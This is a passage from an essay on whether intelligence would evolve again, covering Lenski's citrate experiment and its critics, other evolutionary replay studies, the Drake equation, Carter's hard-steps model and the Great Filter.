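| Ancestor and early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The mutation that let cells use citrate was probably slightly useful from the start. But early in the experiment, many other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and cells with them would have driven a weak citrate user extinct before it could improve. Then the population's adaptation to glucose made the citrate mutation harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and by then the large gains on glucose had mostly run out, so a benefit of 2.4% was enough for a citrate user to survive.

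In this case, then, potentiation meant that later mutations partly restored an opportunity that earlier ones had closed. Leon and colleagues suspect that a mutation in the gene *nadR* helped to close it, and all twelve populations have mutations in *nadR*. If they are right, the other eleven may have failed to evolve the ability to use citrate because they adapted to glucose in such a similar way. Parallel evolution would then partly explain why the innovation was so rare.

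### Was it only the conditions?

The strongest challenge came from Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), microbiologists at the University of Idaho, in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*. They grew the bacteria on citrate alone, or on citrate plus a little glucose or glycerol that ran out long before the next weekly transfer, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations and the refinements came within 100, although this usually took several weeks because starving cells rarely divide. At least six of the mutants came from the LTEE's own ancestral strain. The genetic changes were of the same kind as those in the LTEE, and the team concluded that the rarity of Lenski's mutant was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

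Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggested a reason for the difference. Cells lose extra copies of a gene at a rate of about 1% per generation. In the LTEE, the bacteria go without glucose for only part of each day. Cells with extra copies of *citT* would gain a small advantage during those hours, then lose the copies or fall behind when all the cells were growing on glucose again. This intermittent selection would explain the long delay without a potentiating mutation.

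Leon and colleagues replied that experiments with starving cells address a different question. When cells have nothing else to eat, a mutation that lets in citrate helps them regardless of their other mutations, because they face no competitors growing on glucose. This seems right. Intermittent selection can explain a long delay, but early and late clones faced the same conditions in Blount's replays, and only the late ones evolved citrate use. The critics did establish the important point that how contingent a trait is depends on how strongly the environment favours it, since citrate use evolved rarely in one regime and almost routinely in another.

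Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, restated the case with a new emphasis on the starting strain. The LTEE strain is missing five DNA letters from a gene that helps to switch on the succinate transporter. K-12, another common laboratory strain, has a working version, so it needs one fewer mutation. They think that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly. Nobody has run that experiment, but if they are right, the result depended on a small deletion in the ancestor's past, the kind of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

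Conway Morris accepts that the citrate users arose by luck but calls the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* can too, thanks to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. Life as a whole would be little different if this population had never evolved the ability. The argument is fair for citrate but less convincing for intelligence, because an animal lineage that fails to evolve a large brain cannot acquire one from another lineage.

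A better argument for Conway Morris's side may be that a trait can depend on earlier steps and still be very likely to evolve in the long run, with only its timing left to chance. Blount describes a 2009 study by Matthew Dick and colleagues on bryozoans, tiny colonial sea animals. Two of their innovations, a protective shield and a water-filled sac beneath it, required a particular kind of spine to evolve first. They appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spines, but each evolved several times. The ability to use citrate could also be very likely in the long run, even though it evolved in only one of twelve flasks.

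### Starting further apart

The LTEE populations all began with the same genes, while the lineages in Gould's replay would have had very different ones. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* (N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two species whose ancestors separated hundreds of millions of years ago but which still share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes. The team evolved fission yeast for 10,000 generations in the conditions an earlier experiment had used for budding yeast. Ten of the fifteen populations lasted to the end, and all ten became fitter.

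Evolution was fairly repeatable within fission yeast. Five of the ten populations had mutations in or near *pyk1*, a gene involved in breaking down sugar. But the genes that mutated most often in budding yeast, which help to make adenine or control mating, were not targets of selection in fission yeast. Some of this difference arose because the budding yeast strain had a defective gene that caused a toxic substance to build up, and mutations elsewhere in the adenine pathway relieved the problem. This weakens the comparison as evidence for the influence of ancient history. The LTEE bacteria also repeatedly evolved mutations in their version of *pyk1*, although they are far more distantly related to either yeast than the yeasts are to each other.

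Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, separated chance from history more cleanly. They studied a family of proteins that help control when animal cells die. By comparing the versions found in living animals, they inferred the sequences of ancestral proteins, some older than the Burgess Shale, and made them in the laboratory. They then put six proteins, four ancient and two modern human, into viruses that could multiply well only if the protein bound the right partner. Three had to stop binding a protein called NOXA, and the other three had to start binding it. Each protein evolved in four separate runs, so differences between runs of the same protein measured the effect of chance, and differences between proteins measured the effect of history.

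All 24 runs evolved the required binding, but through very different mutations. Of 100 mutations that became reasonably common in at least one run, 73 appeared in only one. The effect of history grew steadily with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins until it outweighed chance, and runs that began with distant relatives had almost no mutations in common. Conway Morris could rightly cite the repeated evolution of the function, and Gould the different mutations that produced it.

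### Replaying the evolution of learning

Bacteria and proteins are far from having minds, but digital organisms can at least evolve simple behaviour. These are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete to reproduce. In 2023 Austin Ferguson and Charles Ofria studied populations of them that had evolved associative learning. The organisms had to follow a path and learn during their lives which signal meant a left turn and which a right. Ferguson and Ofria ran analytic replays, restarting evolution from successive ancestors of the learners and counting how often learning evolved again. The chance that it would did not rise smoothly along the lineage, and a single mutation could increase it sharply.

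This extends the idea of potentiating mutations from metabolism to a basic ingredient of intelligence. It also suggests that a lineage can be close to evolving learning without showing any outward sign. But the researchers had built a world in which learning gave an advantage, and linking a signal to a turn is much simpler than a crow's flexible problem-solving.

### What 51 studies found

In a 2018 review, Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Thirty-five used parallel replays, five used analytic replays and fourteen tested populations with different histories; some used more than one design. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety, so the results cannot be used to estimate a general rate of repeatability. Still, populations that started out the same usually improved by similar amounts. They differed more in their other traits, and still more in their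 genes and individual mutations. Some populations diverged more sharply. When Sinéad Collins and Graham Bell raised five populations of algae in extra carbon dioxide, the algae adapted in two very different ways.

Selection often made populations with different histories converge, as it did on maltose. They converged less when they had been apart for longer or had come from more different environments. The protein experiment supports this pattern over much greater evolutionary distances, at least for the mutations involved, and so do the yeast results, with the reservation about the defective strain. Together with the weaker convergence that Ord and Summers found between distantly related wild animals, these results make a reasonable case that history matters more the further back a replay begins.

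These results don't tell us how likely intelligence is to evolve again. Each LTEE flask held about 500 million cells at its daily peak, so most simple mutations arose repeatedly, whereas large animals live in much smaller populations, where a useful mutation may take a long time to appear. The flasks also had no mass extinctions, so the experiment could not test Gould's claim that survival in a catastrophe is a lottery. Citrate use needed only a few mutations in a cell that already had the right transporter, while a large brain requires changes to many genes and to the way an animal develops, feeds and raises its young.

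The experimenters also controlled what selection favoured, which can greatly affect how quickly a trait evolves. In the citrate dispute, the same trait took 15 years to evolve under weak selection and a few weeks under strong selection. To apply these results to intelligence, one would need to know how often natural environments favour it strongly enough to outweigh the energy a large brain uses, and for how long.

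## Estimating how often intelligence evolves on other planets

People who want to estimate how often intelligence evolves on other planets usually put all their ignorance into one number. It comes from an equation that the American astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 for a meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI):

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The Drake equation multiplies seven factors to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect. R is the rate at which suitable stars form, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star that has planets. Life begins on a fraction f_l of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of the intelligent species develop detectable technology, and L is how long they send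 signals. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, point out that we can observe only three of the seven factors, so the equation can yield almost any answer.

Gould's question is about f_i, although the boundary between f_i and f_c is vague. If a crow counts as intelligent, f_i may be fairly high, and most of the difficult steps fall under f_c. But most people who argue about f_i mean intelligence capable of technology, so their f_i covers everything between the first cells and a species like ours.

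### High and low values

Carl Sagan attended Drake's meeting, where the participants put f_i close to 1. In *Cosmos* (1980) he was more cautious and put f_i × f_c at about one in a hundred. Ernst Mayr thought f_i was close to zero. He argued this from the count of phyla that he used against Sagan, and also from a count of species. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) recounts his second argument, that only our species evolved high intelligence out of about 50 billion that have lived on Earth.

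Mayr was counting species, but f_i is a fraction of planets. If every species had a one in 50 billion chance of becoming intelligent, a planet with 50 billion species would produce at least one intelligent species about 63% of the time. Sagan replied instead that if Earth is a fair sample, other planets should resemble it, and if it is not, neither Mayr nor anyone else can extrapolate from it.

Conway Morris thinks that intelligence is likely once life exists but that life itself may be rare, which implies a high f_i and possibly a very low f_l. In *Wonderful Life*, Gould suspected that the origin of life was virtually inevitable but thought humanlike intelligence extremely unlikely. The product of the two factors could be equally small on either view, so the absence of detected signals does not help decide between them.

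Gould had been less pessimistic a few years earlier. In "SETI and the Wisdom of Casey Stengel", an essay in *The Flamingo's Smile* (1985), he defended the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, having signed a petition for it that Sagan organised. He argued that the unpredictability of evolution makes a second humanoid species absurdly unlikely but does not rule out intelligence in some other kind of body. He thought the search was a long shot worth taking because success would matter so much. This view treats f_i as unknown rather than close to zero, which is closer to the "I simply do not know" of *Wonderful Life* than to that book's preface.

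In a 2018 paper on why we see no aliens, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord let f_i range from 0.001 to 1, with each order of magnitude equally likely.

### The observation selection effect

The figure of 63% is based on treating Earth as a planet picked at random from all those with life. But we could not have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because observers can exist only where the steps that produce them have happened.

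Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that its own planet produced intelligence, so the fact that ours did is no reason to prefer either hypothesis. They are examining the argument that, because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it in machines before long. They conclude that this selection effect weakens the argument at most moderately, depending on how one reasons about observers.

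Traits that our evolution did not require are better evidence. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and the two figures seem equally likely. We would exist with or without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower one. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in octopuses and crows, because it evolved outside our line of descent.

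To see how far this evidence reaches, it helps to split f_i into three factors:

f_i = a × b × c

Here a is the chance that a planet with life evolves animals with nervous systems, b the chance that some of these animals then evolve flexible problem-solving, and c the chance that one of them then evolves a mind capable of technology. Octopuses and crows are good evidence that b is high, but they are no evidence about a, because they inherited nerve cells from an ancestor they share with us. Shulman and Bostrom add that this ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, much as a potentiating mutation makes a later trait possible.

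Octopuses and crows are also weak evidence about c, since their brains may work in ways that evolution cannot easily extend to humanlike thought. Lineweaver's isolated continents are evidence about c, but only against a value close to 1.

Some philosophers think our existence is evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. They accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the principle that anyone who exists should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that this principle makes the easy hypothesis 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one before any fossil evidence is considered. But anyone who accepts the principle and gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a universe. That seems a good reason not to use the principle to settle f_i.

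### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our evolution as another kind of evidence. Intelligent life took more than four billion years to appear on Earth, and the Sun burns steadily for about ten billion. In 1983 Carter argued that the similarity of these timescales is a strange coincidence, because evolution and nuclear fusion have no obvious connection. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it, and the few that do must produce it within their star's lifetime.

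A hard step, in this argument, is a transition needed for intelligent observers whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose that a step happens at a constant average rate λ once the previous step is complete. The probability that it happens within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the average wait, 1/λ, is much longer than t. So twice the time gives twice the chance. With n hard steps the chances multiply, and because the steps must happen in order, one divides by n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1):

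P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance therefore grows as tⁿ, and four hard steps are sixteen times as likely to be complete in twice the time. But we can observe only a planet that finished before its habitable window, T, closed. Dividing by the probability of finishing within T removes the rates:

P(all n steps by time t, given all n by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The average finishing time under this formula is T × n/(n + 1). On the successful planets, the steps fall like n points scattered at random over the window, so they are evenly spaced on average, and the average time left after the last step equals the average gap between steps.

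If a planet's habitable window lasts 5.5 billion years and intelligence requires four hard steps, the last step should come at 5.5 × 4/5 = 4.4 billion years, leaving 1.1 billion. Many estimates put Earth close to this position. The number of hard steps, n, can also be estimated from the timing, since it is roughly the time used divided by the time left. If Earth's window is 6.4 billion years, 2.0 billion remain after the same 4.4 billion, and n falls to 2.2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how long Earth will stay habitable as the Sun brightens. In 1983 Carter assumed that about half the window remained and inferred one or two hard steps. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, assumed that only about one billion years remained and raised the number to five or six.

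Even if we know the length of the window, we cannot precisely estimate the number of hard steps (n) from one planet. Among planets where intelligence evolves within a window of 5.5 billion years, it would appear as late as it did on Earth 20% of the time if there were one hard step, and as early as it did on Earth 7% of the time if there were twelve.

The table compares the even spacing with the dates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, for a 5.2-billion-year window that opened 4.2 billion years ago. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi.

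| Step | Average time predicted for four hard steps (billions of years after the window opened) | Approximate time on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Sexual reproduction | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Human intelligence | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The model fits the dates well, but this is not very impressive, because it allows each date to vary by about a billion years and researchers chose the steps already knowing roughly when they happened. Life could still be rare, as Conway Morris believes, even though it appeared early on Earth, which many people take as a sign that its origin was easy. In this model, the first of four hard steps would come that early about a quarter of the time. A hard step could also tend to come early if it had to happen before a faster transition into a dead end, as *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022)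 suggests.

Because the rates cancel, the timing can suggest how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. If each of four steps takes ten times as long as the window on average, about four planets in a million complete all four in time. If each takes a hundred times as long as the window, about four in ten billion do. Observers on those planets would see the same spacing in both cases.

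### How rare is rare?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the four steps in the table and estimated how long each takes on average. They first assumed that each average was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a few minutes, the time a bacterium needs to divide, and ten billion billion years. They then adjusted these probabilities to fit the dates, allowing for the selection effect.

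Before the adjustment, they gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has a better than 1% chance of completing all four steps in time. Afterwards, that probability fell to 0.03%, and they gave about 89% to a chance below one in 10²⁴, which is roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe. Two of them, Sandberg and Drexler, had used 0.001 as their lowest value for f_i three years before. The two results are not directly comparable, because the four steps include the origin of life, so the later result is an estimate of f_l × f_i.

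The extreme figures depend heavily on the upper limit of ten billion billion years. The dates make very short waits unlikely, but they fit a long wait and an absurdly long one about equally well, so the limit largely determines how much probability the absurdly long waits receive and how rare intelligence appears to be. The limit would have to be lowered to about four billion years to give even odds that the chance of success is better than 10%. That is shorter than the habitable window, so choosing it would amount to assuming that no step was hard.

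Lineweaver objected that other planets may not go through the same transitions at all, according to a letter answering him in the journal Inference. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, most observers would have evolved that way, and we should expect to find that route in our own past. This answer is reasonable if we are typical observers, which nobody can check.

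### Did the steps have to wait for the planet?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had struggled to think of anything that could have greatly delayed our arrival, but geologists can easily point to a lack of oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The air has reliably held that much for only about 400 million years, so humans could not have lived during the first 91% of the Earth's history. Fire needs even more, about 88% of today's level.

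If intelligence became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another billion years, we evolved early in that period. A single hard step would happen that early about 29% of the time, so the timing is compatible with a hard step but doesn't require one.

Carter answers that the oxygen came from living things. Cyanobacteria produced it by photosynthesis, and it built up as other organisms died and their carbon was buried. If the rise of oxygen had to wait for an improbable biological innovation, it was part of a hard step rather than an alternative to one. Mills and colleagues respond that once oxygen-producing photosynthesis existed, the rise may have been only a matter of time. Much then depends on whether that kind of photosynthesis was hard to evolve.

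Defenders of hard steps can also say that appealing to a slow planet replaces one coincidence with another. If oxygen usually builds up much faster than stars age, we should again expect to be on a younger planet. If it usually takes longer, most planets never get enough, and the hard step is geological. Mills and colleagues accept that a geological version of the model would survive in that case, and they say nobody knows whether the Earth was fast, slow or typical. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. Short waits became more probable, but the model still assigned over 60% of the probability to a chance below one in 10¹².

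Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Vermeij argued that evolutionary singularities, which are traits or transitions known to have arisen only once, may also have arisen in lineages that died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in photosynthetic bacteria roughly 100 million years ago, independently of the much older event that led to plants. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that cells had taken in photosynthetic bacteria twice.

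Alternatively, the first lineage to evolve a trait may have prevented any later lineage from evolving it. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* applies this idea to phototrophy, the ability to live on light, which arose just twice. One system uses chlorophyll and the other uses retinal, a pigment also found in animal eyes. In a mathematical model of both, chlorophyll's bulky machinery captures more energy in dim light, while the small retinal proteins yield more energy for their size in bright light. Because one of the two is best at every light level, a new, inefficient system would be outcompeted wherever it appeared. Chlorophyll could probably establish itself second because, unlike retinal, it also lets cells build their own food from carbon dioxide.

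The model gives good reason to think that latecomers would fail, but it doesn't show that the first arrivals evolved easily. Competition from a first arrival also can't explain why that arrival took so long. Phototrophy is at least 3.5 billion years old, whereas the earliest firm evidence of eukaryotes dates from about two billion years after the first signs of life. Carter's argument rests on dates, so it doesn't need the claim that each step happened only once. It would be weakened more if complex cells had evolved several times and all but one lineage had vanished, because the average wait could not then have been enormous.

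Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, offer a reason to expect hard steps that does not depend on when the steps happened or whether they happened only once. A genetic code is useless without molecules that can read it, and the instructions for making those molecules are written in the code, so the two had to become established together. The researchers see a similar problem in symbolic language, which needs speakers and interpreters at once. Only the difficulty of evolving language would lower f_i, because the genetic code is part of the origin of life. The idea is a conjecture, and a code and its readers might have improved together in small stages.

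Astronomers may eventually be able to test some of these ideas. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Red dwarfs are small stars that can last a hundred times as long as the Sun. Under the hard-steps model, the chance of success grows as tⁿ, so completing four hard steps would be 100 million times as likely on an equally suitable planet around a red dwarf. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that such planets must be very poor places for complex life, since otherwise we would expect to be living on one. But most of the red dwarfs' lifetime is still to come, so this inference depends on comparing us with observers who do not yet exist.

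### The Great Filter

In an essay from the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that colonises much of the universe. They include the origin of life, complex cells, sex, large animals and intelligent tool users. Since we see no sign that anyone has completed all nine, he argued that at least one must be very improbable. He called the improbable step or steps the Great Filter.

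The argument limits only the product of the probabilities. Suppose the galaxy has had ten billion suitable planets and none has produced a spreading civilisation. The chance that a suitable planet produces one is then probably not much more than one in ten billion. If f_i is itself that small, as Gould's preface might suggest, no other step needs to be improbable. If intelligence evolves on one life-bearing planet in ten, the other steps must have a combined probability of about one in a billion.

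If intelligence evolves easily, some other step must be improbable to explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. That step could be the origin of life, and Conway Morris favours this combination of rare life and likely intelligence. Otherwise the improbable step lies in our future, perhaps because technological species nearly always destroy themselves or because travel between the stars is impractical. Evidence that intelligence evolves easily is therefore bad news for us unless life is rare. Evidence about crows and octopuses has only a limited effect here, because the improbable step could still lie between their kind of intelligence and technology.

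The silence may also be weaker evidence than Hanson supposed. Mills and colleagues note that most SETI researchers do not find it puzzling, because so little of the sky has been searched. Spahn and Teufl modelled the chance that we would have detected a signal in the roughly 65 years we have been able to. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance was below 42%, and it fell below 6% if life on other planets also needs about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age. These results cover only signals from within a limited distance. They do not explain why no older civilisation has spread across the galaxy, which would take roughly 100 million years even in slow ships.

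If fossils on Mars showed that life began there independently, the origin of life would probably not be the filter, and a filter in our future would become more likely. But meteorites have carried rock between Mars and the Earth, and Carter thinks it plausible that life began on Mars and reached the Earth this way. If Martian life turned out to be related to ours, it would show only that life began once and spread from one planet to the other.
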